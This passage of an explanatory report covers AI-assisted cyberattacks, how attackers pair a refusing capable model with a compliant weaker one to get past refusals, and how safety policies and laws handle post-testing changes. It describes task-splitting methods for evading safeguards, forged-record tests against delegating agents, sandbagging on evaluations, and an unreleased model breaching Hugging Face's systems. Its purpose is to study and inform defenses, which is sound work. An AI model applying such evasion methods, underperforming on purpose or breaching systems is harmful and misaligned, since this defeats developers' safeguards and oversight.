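Several security specialists doubted the whole account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could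 get so much more out of these models than everyone else. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that people seeking favourable regulation were manipulating him.

Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because without technical evidence outsiders can't check how many organisations the group attacked or how much of the work Claude did. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue's entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, describes the techniques in detail but relies on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. The charge of marketing is harder to assess. Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, but its account includes the invented passwords, which an advertisement would probably have left out.

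Anthropic has since reported more cases of this kind in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Reuters, AI carried out or coordinated most of them, often with people acting as overseers. CyberScoop reports that they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. These cases make it less likely that the 2025 campaign was an exception, but the same company reported them.

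### What the tests before release had said

Anthropic's report on the campaign does not name the Claude model the group used. When the company detected the operation, its newest models were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and the slightly improved Opus 4.1.

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic gave it 30 attempts at each hacking challenge in a series. The model solved all 11 easy web challenges but neither of the two hard ones. It also solved two of four challenges that involved a network of several computers, and Anthropic noted that this was the first time a Claude model had solved one without assistance. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so it relied on judgement when it concluded that its new models did not have catastrophically risky cyber capabilities.

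Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) found that Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks but had trouble keeping to a long plan when something unexpected happened. The group's scaffold did much of the work of keeping to the plan by recording progress and managing the phases. The evaluation may therefore have described the model accurately but been a poor guide to what it could do with the scaffold.

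Anthropic had anticipated something like the campaign in a threat scenario where a highly skilled group ran many operations in parallel, possibly with a harness built by experts. It had tested Opus 4 with Incalmo on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each, but reported only that the model generally did better than its predecessor. Anthropic considered Opus 4.1 a small update, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a reduced set of cyber tests and no new testing by outside government partners. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges, two more than Opus 4.

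Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after it had detected the campaign. The new model was better at hacking than any earlier Claude model, but Anthropic reported that the specialists who tested it found it could not carry out mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. On five of the simulated networks, neither Sonnet 4.5 nor any earlier model captured any important asset. Anthropic had stopped using Incalmo for these tests and gave the models only a command line. It warned that combining better scaffolding, more tokens and repeated attempts might bring out considerably more ability than its tests had measured.

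This is hard to reconcile with a campaign in which an earlier model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The difference is partly because the tests measured whether a model could complete an attack alone, while the group's operators chose targets, approved steps and discarded false results. The tests were also meant to detect signs of catastrophic harm, and a few successful break-ins fall well short of that. Some of the real targets may have had weaker defences than the simulated networks, and the 80% to 90% estimate may be too high. The published evidence doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

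A closer test would have given an experienced operator the model, a program to track the plan and a few minutes for each decision. It would have used many networks with defences of varying strength and counted how many the operator could enter in a week, with and without the model.

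## Models that are safe alone and harmful together

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to get past Claude's safeguards before it could use the model in an attack. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker may not need to do this. It gave the first systematic account of how two models, often from different developers, can together do harm that neither does alone. The attacker combines a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that complies but usually does the job badly.

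Many harmful tasks have a part that is hard but innocent and a part that is harmful but easy. The attacker can give the first part to the capable model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the second to the weaker one. Suppose the capable model completes the hard part 80% of the time and always refuses the harmful part, while the weaker model completes the hard part 5% of the time and the harmful part 60% of the time. If the parts are independent, the chances of finishing the whole task are:

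- capable model alone: 0.8 × 0 = 0
- weaker model alone: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03
- each model doing the part it is better at: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

These numbers are invented, but one of the pairs that Jones and colleagues tested came close to them.

### Two ways to divide a task

In the first design, a person decides how to split a whole class of tasks. The capable model makes something harmless, such as a working program or a picture, and the weaker model then alters it.

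The second design is for tasks with no obvious way to split them. The weaker model proposes three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, and the capable model solves them. The weaker model then attempts the original task with those solutions as examples. In both designs, the capable model receives only harmless requests and produces only harmless answers.

Dividing a task might help even without a second model, so Jones and colleagues also had the weaker model do every part itself to see how much of the gain came from the capable model.

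### What the pairs achieved

The researchers used four types of task. A person divided the task into parts for two of them, which were writing working programs that contain a deliberate security flaw and making explicit images. The weaker model divided the task for the other two, which were writing hacking scripts and writing posts that would turn particular social media users against a politician. The table gives success rates in percent. The capable model was DALL-E 3 for images and Claude 3 Opus for everything else.

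| Task | Weaker model | Capable model alone | Weaker model alone | Weaker model doing every part | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a flaw | Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Images, yoga poses | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
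| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.5 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Posts aimed at one user | Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Posts aimed at two users | Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

The first row shows the largest gain in that experiment. Gains were smaller for other weaker models because they were less safe to begin with. Mistral 7B wrote flawed programs 24.3% of the time alone and 49.7% with Opus, and Mixtral's rate rose from 25.3% to 31.3%.

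Most of the improvement in the posts aimed at one user came from dividing the task. Opus added only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. It added 8.4 points when the same posts had to work on two users, which is harder.

Refusal rates support the explanation. Opus refused every request for a flawed program, while Mistral and Mixtral refused almost none. When paired with Opus, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did worse than the 7-billion version (4% against 10%), probably because it refused much more often, which makes a model less useful to an attacker even if it is more skilled.

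### Why both tests can be right

The argument has four steps:

1. Tested alone, the capable model does not produce the harmful output, because it refuses.
2. Tested alone, the weaker model almost never produces it, because it lacks the skill.
3. Both results are correct.
4. One person can use both models, and together they often produce the output.

Two models can each correctly pass a misuse test without this showing that the pair is safe. Testing each model alone wrongly assumes that an attacker must complete the whole task with that model. Jones and colleagues define misuse without this assumption. In their definition, an attacker has a set of models and a limited number of turns. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt and sees the output. The attacker succeeds if any output meets the harmful goal. An ordinary misuse test is the special case in which the set contains one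 model.

Testing with refusals removed, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss, avoids part of this problem because it measures the capable model's skill directly. If that model fails at a task even when it complies, a partner that contributes only compliance is unlikely to help. Developers go wrong when they find a dangerous skill and then count refusals as sufficient protection. Even refusals that work perfectly may not stop an attacker who combines models, because the attacker never asks the capable model for anything it would refuse.

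The willing partner is also easy to find, because people can fine-tune away an open-weight model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Joining skill with skill

Two models can also have complementary skills, with no refusal involved. For example, one might be good at reading scientific images and the other at planning experiments. Removing refusals doesn't help a tester find the combined ability, because neither model has all of it.

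Combining models also improves results on harmless tasks, but unevenly. *COMED* (Alballa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that consulting other models can produce correct answers that no model reaches alone, but can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Its method therefore consults other models selectively, and it raised GPT-5.5's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 23.1% to 28.1%. *MoCo* (2026) compared many ways to combine models and found that the combinations beat individual models in 61% of settings. These gains are much smaller than the jump from 3% to 43%, as one would expect when no model is withholding a skill it already has.

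Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, put the general problem in mathematical form. Write cl(A) for everything a system can eventually do if it starts with the capabilities in A. Suppose that u and v together make a forbidden capability f possible, and that neither does so alone. Then

cl({u}) = {u}, cl({v}) = {v}, but cl({u, v}) = {u, v, f}.

An agent with u and an agent with v each pass a check for f, but the system that combines them fails it. This is true whether v is a second skill or the absence of refusals.

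Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied the same effect for decades. The methods for checking AI systems are new, and Spera's company has a provisional patent on them. Steps that need several earlier ones together are common, appearing in 42.6% of 900 records of ordinary tool use. But the methods require a list of which capabilities combine and what they produce, and nobody has such a list for general-purpose models.

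In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar conclusion about groups of agents, including agents that have each been proved safe. They also show that no algorithm can decide, for every agent able to run arbitrary programs, whether the agent will run a dangerous one. This doesn't stop a developer from checking a restricted system, such as an agent that can run only a few approved programs.

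### Could the attacker get the same help elsewhere?

An attacker may be able to get the innocent code from a public website or a competent programmer, in which case the capable model saves some time but adds little danger. Jones and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a control in which Llama 2 70B had to write the innocent program itself and reached only 3.3%. They did not compare the capable model with a search engine or a hired programmer.

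Their results also partly support the objection. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, did nearly as well as Opus when each was paired with Llama 2 70B (39.0% against 42.7%). Withholding Opus would have prevented little while Haiku was available.

Better evidence comes from Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. A strong model can leave its contribution behind in a weaker system, as when strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues did this through training. They fine-tuned open-weight models that never refuse on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless questions, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured how much of the gap to the stronger model the training closed:

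(score after training − score before) ÷ (stronger model's score − score before).

For Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, the result was about 39%. Training on open textbooks, or on the weaker model's own answers, had little effect or made the results worse, so the stronger model supplied something those sources did not. However, the textbooks only went up to undergraduate level, and specialist literature might have done better.

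The effect grew when the answers came from newer models. Training the same open-weight model on answers from Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of the gap. A developer who publishes a model's parameters therefore can't treat its skill as fixed, even if nobody invents a new training method.

The percentages measure the quality of written answers, not whether anyone could carry out the procedures. They come from an AI grader that agreed with human experts on 88% of the comparisons the experts judged. But when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the grader marked down only about half of those answers. One mistake can ruin a procedure, so the real gain could be much smaller than the scores suggest.

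### Modest tasks and modest attacks

The tasks in the 2024 study were far from catastrophic. Each program fitted in a single file, and Claude 3 Opus itself wrote the programming and hacking exercises. GPT-4 graded everything except the images and also simulated the social media users. Jones and colleagues reply that they did not tune their method to GPT-4's grading, and that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be an artefact of it. Their reply is convincing for the flawed programs but less so for the posts, where the result depends on GPT-4's predictions of how people would react.

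They also expect the danger to grow as both models in a pair improve. The pair's success rate may well rise, but its advantage over the weaker model alone can shrink. Mixtral was already fairly good at writing flawed programs, and pairing it with Opus raised the success rate by only 6 points. An attacker whose open-weight model can do the whole job doesn't need a second one.

Reports of real misuse show people using several models, with limited results so far. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer. ChatGPT refused the developer's direct requests, so the developer asked for innocuous components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the developer abilities unavailable from public sources.

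OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the case that most resembles the 2024 study. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user also described colleagues running open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own computers. The case shows that an operation can go ahead after a model refuses to help, but there is no evidence that another model wrote the plan, and people could have written it without AI. The campaign reached few people, and its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts.

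AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a more damaging case. A person or small group with limited skills broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, using models from at least two commercial providers. The attacker used one model as the main tool for planning and programming, and turned to the other when stuck inside a victim's network. AWS does not mention refusals, so the attacker seems to have been combining the models' skills, or just getting a second opinion. The break-ins relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and the attacker mostly failed against better-defended targets.

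### Testing against every other model

Fifty models form 1,225 possible pairs, not counting larger groups, different tools or unreleased models. No developer can test every combination. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations for as long as a model is available, because each new release by any developer creates new pairs. Continued testing helps mainly with hosted models, because a developer can still withdraw them.

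A developer can test fewer combinations by choosing partner models for what they would contribute. When the concern is one model's skill combined with another's willingness to help with harmful tasks, one good open-weight model that doesn't refuse can stand in for many. The developer of a capable model can give it only the harmless parts of a harmful task and measure how much its answers help the open-weight model. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models run the reverse test before release, measuring how much their model gains from a stronger one and allowing for later improvements in stronger models.

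Neither test covers combinations of different models' skills very well, because the model that supplies the missing skill may be a specialised one that the developer has never heard of.

### Products that add a weaker model

Some products already combine strong and weak models to save money. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how this affects a system's resistance to false information. They planted forged records in a store of files and asked Claude Code and Codex questions about the files. Each forgery had two signs that a careful reader could notice, one of them a date earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct. The strong model either read the files itself or had to send another model to read them and report back.

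The table shows how many of 180 questions each arrangement got wrong by accepting the forgery. In Claude Code, the strong model was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker model was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the strong model was GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker model was GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model works alone | Strong model sends weaker one | Strong model sends its equal |
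|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forged files | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation was harmless when the model reading the files was as strong as the one delegating to it. In Claude Code, with several forged files, the strong model noticed the missing source details every time it read the files itself. When a weaker model read them instead, its reports mentioned the missing details in only 96 of 180 cases, so the strong model never received much of the evidence that would have warned it.

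The title overstates the result a little, since the combined system made far fewer errors than the weaker model alone in the second row. Having a strong model read the files itself did not always prevent errors either. Codex's strong model accepted 172 of 180 when the forgery was instead a notice presented as a correction to the earlier record. Wang and Mannby also made the products delegate, which the products may not always do in normal use.

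The problem was fairly easy to reduce. In a smaller test, a warning that the files might be unreliable cut the errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. But a developer who had tested only the strong model would have had little reason to add one.

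## How safety policies and laws treat changes made after testing

Developers mostly decide for themselves, under voluntary safety policies, whether earlier tests still apply after a released product changes, such as when the developer adds a weaker model or a customer connects the product to a laboratory database. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a policy. Laws in the European Union and California add some duties. These policies and laws differ mainly in what triggers a new assessment, which may be the passage of time, a jump in capability, a new use, or the amount of compute used for further training.

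### Anthropic's test under version 2

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a margin of six times the compute. In October 2024, version 2 dropped the fixed margin and required Anthropic to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A technique counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure.

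Anthropic therefore had to allow for ordinary progress in prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, but not for a breakthrough or a private tool. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign mostly connected programs that anyone can download, so their additions would probably have counted as widely accessible. A drug company's confidential database would not have counted, even if it supplied the knowledge the model lacked.

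To clear a model, Anthropic had to do four things:

1. Identify the most likely and most serious ways someone could cause harm with it.
2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
3. Show that researchers could not get useful results from a version without safety training, allowing for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker would have.
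4. Forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests.

If it could not make this case, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. The policy also included a safety margin in case a customer modified the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or a thief stole it and improved it over the following months. Anthropic admitted that the effects of such changes were very difficult to estimate.

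A full assessment was due if automated test scores had risen since the last one by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would raise them. Effective compute is a measure much like the compute-equivalent gain. A full assessment was also due if six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated since the last one. These checks applied to existing models too, so a released model could need a new assessment because scaffolds had improved, even if its parameters had not changed.

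For gradual progress, the six-month rule was the stricter one. Anthropic's informal estimate was that post-training enhancements are worth a threefold increase in training compute each year. Six months of that is worth a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Reaching a factor of 4 would take

log 4 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.26 years,

or about 15 months. A single new tool could pass the fourfold mark at once, but Anthropic's automated tests would register this only if they included the tool.

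In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not fully complied with its first policy. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict a margin with confidence. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal.

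### Risk Reports replace the test

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high, either. Laboratory studies gave better evidence, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

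Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains neither the "surprising advances" test nor the fourfold and six-month triggers. Its main text gives no instructions on elicitation. Anthropic no longer has to treat a model as over a threshold when the company cannot show otherwise. It kept a set of capability thresholds, though none for cyberattacks, and promised to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

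Anthropic also weakened its commitment to pause. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It still promises to delay highly capable models in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

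The main replacement for the old test is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and describes the evidence about their capabilities, the safeguards and the overall risk. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A similar rule covers models it uses internally.

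Under Anthropic's policy, a new scaffold for an old model does not clearly trigger a separate analysis, because the rule requiring one concerns the release of a more capable model. The next Risk Report would cover the old model, but the policy does not require Anthropic to test that model in the company's newest products. A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may follow six months later. A change made just after the first report's cut-off date could therefore go about seven months without a published analysis.

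The new system is broader in one respect, because every public model now appears in a report at least twice a year, whereas version 2 required no further testing of a model that met neither trigger. But the old test committed Anthropic to a particular action if it was unsure, and a report mainly requires it to explain its reasoning. Outside review is compulsory only in limited cases. These include heavily redacted reports on models that can automate AI research and, since April 2026, requests from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

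### OpenAI's thresholds for models with tools

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about elicitation. Testers should approximate everything the assumed attacker could get out of the model by using its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the model's parameters, testers should also fine-tune it, as they did with gpt-oss. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's capabilities and allows for this uncertainty, but it does not specify how large a margin to use.

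OpenAI's framework applies again after release if a significant change in how the company deploys a model makes the earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". Such changes include allowing fine-tuning, releasing the model's parameters and adding significant new features. A new agent also needs an assessment if it substantially advances the frontier of capability. An internal safety group decides unclear cases. OpenAI relied on Astra's earlier biological and cyber results for its always-on agents, called dots. This is consistent with the framework only if those results still applied.

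Two of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds describe a model together with its tools. The cybersecurity threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model". A model can also reach Critical in biology if someone can connect it to equipment that lets it complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. On this wording, a better laboratory robot could push an unchanged model over the threshold. The definition fits the problem well, but OpenAI would have to follow progress in robotics to know when to test again. In the framework, OpenAI promises to monitor new elicitation techniques but does not mention laboratory equipment.

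In practice, OpenAI's margin works as a presumption. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so again on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work with tools.

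The 2025 framework had anticipated an update before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August OpenAI was still planning it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite came after the Astra finding and after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and public release. Controls that stay in place after release can catch some harmful combinations that an earlier test missed, provided the model runs on OpenAI's servers.

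### Google's early-warning tests

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In version 2, from February 2025, Google dropped both numbers and promised to test its most powerful models regularly, including with early-warning tests meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a critical capability level. Google wrote that its testers try to give the model scaffolding and other additions similar to those later systems will probably have. If progress made the safety buffer too small, Google could test more often or change the score that raises the alarm.

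Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind describes the framework as a way to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle", which should include the period after release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a stricter security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. If Google later adds a tool without publishing a new result, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company examined the change or overlooked it.

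### What the EU asks developers to test

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

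Under the Code, testers must elicit the model's capabilities as well as the attackers they are worried about could, for example by adjusting the scaffold, tools and computing time or by fine-tuning the model. They must also test the model in the way people are expected to use it. The developer works out this expected use from the systems it plans to build with the model and any systems it knows of that already use similar models. So if it knows that similar models already run in coding agents with persistent memory, it should test its own model in a comparable agent. None of the company policies requires tests of foreseeable combinations as directly.

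The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for capabilities that improve after the assessment, but it does not set the margin's size. A developer must update its report to the authorities if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Further post-training, new tools, more computing time per task and new integrations can all invalidate those reasons. The developer must also update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed materially or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

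OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts most of this, but its example of a risky integration covers only OpenAI's own systems, while the Code refers to AI systems in general. Integration into a customer's product could still count as a change in the model's "use" under OpenAI's wording, although this is less clear.

Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

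### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model fall on its "provider", usually the company that developed it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain what happens when the model changes. If the original provider trains it further, the result is still the same model and the provider's duties continue. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if

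compute used for the modification ÷ compute used for the original training > 1/3.

If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. One customer gives it a new scaffold and connects it to a specialised chemistry database, which involves no training. A second customer fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of laboratory procedures. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes

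6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 9 × 10²⁰ operations.

A third company retrains the model on 40 trillion tokens.

| Change | Training compute | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and database | 0 | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 9 × 10²⁰ | 0.0003% | No |
| Retraining on 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 40% | Yes |

The first two changes could easily add more dangerous capability than the third, which might only teach the model several new languages. The threshold measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to what a change lets the model do. None of the enhancements in the table from Davidson and colleagues' survey would have crossed it, since the most compute-intensive one used about 10% of the original compute.

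The threshold is easier to reach with smaller models. A third of the computing time that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $1.4 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

The rule has practical advantages. A company can usually work out how much compute it will use before it starts, and thousands of businesses that make small adjustments avoid duties meant for large developers. The customer with the chemistry database may also have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, but those rules depend mainly on a system's purpose, such as hiring or medical care. They would not apply just because a research assistant had gained a dangerous capability.

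### California and "substantially modified" models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

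The law does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for this purpose, does not explain what counts as a substantial modification. Its detailed rule for updating reports applies only to models covered by the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law uses the same phrase, and under it developers would update a model's system card after a substantial modification.

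The phrase fits fine-tuning better than it fits tools. A developer that adds a browser or a new scaffold leaves the parameters unchanged, so it could argue that it has not modified the model. The law also allows the broader reading that a large change in capability counts as a modification.

SB 53 does not cover most customers. The compliance company Secure Privacy notes that the law does not apply to a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model using less compute than the threshold. In the example above, neither the customer with the database nor the one with the small fine-tune would have any duties under the law. Only the third company, with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would exceed the threshold.

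### Who should be responsible for a combination?

If the customer with the chemistry database ends up with a system that can help a novice make a weapon, the customer is still not a new provider under EU law or a frontier developer under California law. The original developer may never learn that the database exists. Both may have followed the rules without either having tested the combination.

One argument for making the original developer responsible is that it can run better tests. It has a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which customers usually lack. It also has specialists and can test a common addition once for everyone. If a thorough test costs $100,000 and 1,000 customers connect the same browser, separate tests would cost $100 million in total.

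The developer of a hosted model also has more control, because it can monitor use across many customers and close accounts, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign. Requiring whoever assembles the combination to test it and report the results would have achieved little in that case, because attackers would not comply. Developers also earn money when customers build on their models, so it seems fair that they pay for some of the testing.

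A developer has no access to a customer's private database or to a tool that someone will write next year, which is one argument against holding it solely responsible for changes made after testing. The customer chooses the permissions and can see all of them. If the developer carried the whole responsibility, customers would have less reason to limit what their agents can reach. Developers might also block useful tools for everyone, including the many customers whose systems pose no serious risk.

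Open-weight models sharpen the disagreement, because a duty to control later combinations would come close to banning the release of their parameters. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy noted that a model might be unable to pass the required safeguard tests if the developer released its parameters or let untrusted users fine-tune it without checks. People who value open models see this as a reason to limit the developer's responsibility, while others see it as a reason to withhold the most capable models.

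Making each party responsible for the harms it can foresee and prevent answers most of these objections. The developer would test the combinations it could reasonably expect, including those built on similar models, much as the EU Code already calls for. It would also publish which tools and scaffolds it had used in testing, so customers could see when their products went beyond them. A customer that added private data or unusual equipment would be responsible for that addition, and the developer would help by testing the customer's system with refusals removed. This would work best for hosted models, where the developer and customer already have a contract.

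For an open-weight model, the developer would have to do its share of the testing before release, using worst-case fine-tuning and good tools. Anyone who later published an improved version would have to test the improvement. The one-third rule misses most such cases, including the biology start-up that METR described, if its retraining used much less compute than the original run. Regulators could set a lower threshold for training in dangerous fields such as virology. A company would then know its duties from its choice of data, without having to run tests to find out whether they were required. Even this threshold would miss a customer who adds only a tool, because that involves no training.

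## What testing one capability at a time can establish

Whoever is responsible for a combination, the evidence about it usually starts with the developer's separate tests of individual capabilities. Suppose every score was below the level the developer considers dangerous. To conclude that later systems built on the model are also safe, the developer needs three premises:

1. The tests found the limit of each capability.
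2. Nothing that anyone adds later raises that limit.
3. No combination of capabilities is more dangerous than its parts.

If any premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the system is safe, although it may be. Small doubts about the premises also add up. If each premise is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 73% when they are independent and could be as low as 70% when they are not.

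### What would support or defeat each premise

The best support for the first premise is another team's serious but failed attempt to raise the score. A single higher score from the same model refutes it, and this happens easily. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports a score of about 33% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Fine-tuning it on successful examples can expose this, but only if the examples are good enough to learn from.

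No test at release can prove the second premise, because it is about the future. Taken literally it is nearly always false, but a developer needs only a weaker version:

measured capability + later gain < dangerous level.

Experiments with coding scaffolds support this version of the claim for additions that only reorganise the steps a strong model takes. Adding a tool that supplies a fact or action the model lacked can make the claim false within a day.

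The third premise is false as a general rule. Jones and colleagues' pairs of models and Willison's three permissions are both counterexamples. A developer can still defend the narrower claim that no system people can realistically build will complete a particular dangerous task. The most convincing evidence is that every system tested fails a step the task requires, since a system can't complete the task without that step.

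### Why nobody can test every combination

With n possible additions, the number of different sets that contain at least one of them is

2ⁿ − 1.

Ten additions give 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,023 sets of any size. A team that needed ten working days to test each set would take about 41 years to test them all. Twenty additions give 1,048,575 sets. These counts treat each addition as either present or absent, although a browser or a fine-tuned model comes in many versions.

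Software testers can cover every pair of the ten additions in six runs. They run the system once with all ten off, then in five more configurations, switching each addition on in a different set of three. Five configurations give exactly ten such sets, one for each addition. Any two additions are on together at least once, because two sets of three chosen from five must overlap. Each is also on at least once without the other, because their sets differ.

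Six runs are practical, but they leave some combinations of three untested. The theft that Willison describes requires three properties together, so testing every pair could fail to reveal it. Each of the five configurations also has six additions switched on, so any dangerous pair is tested alongside four other additions that may interfere with it.

### Why switching everything on is not enough

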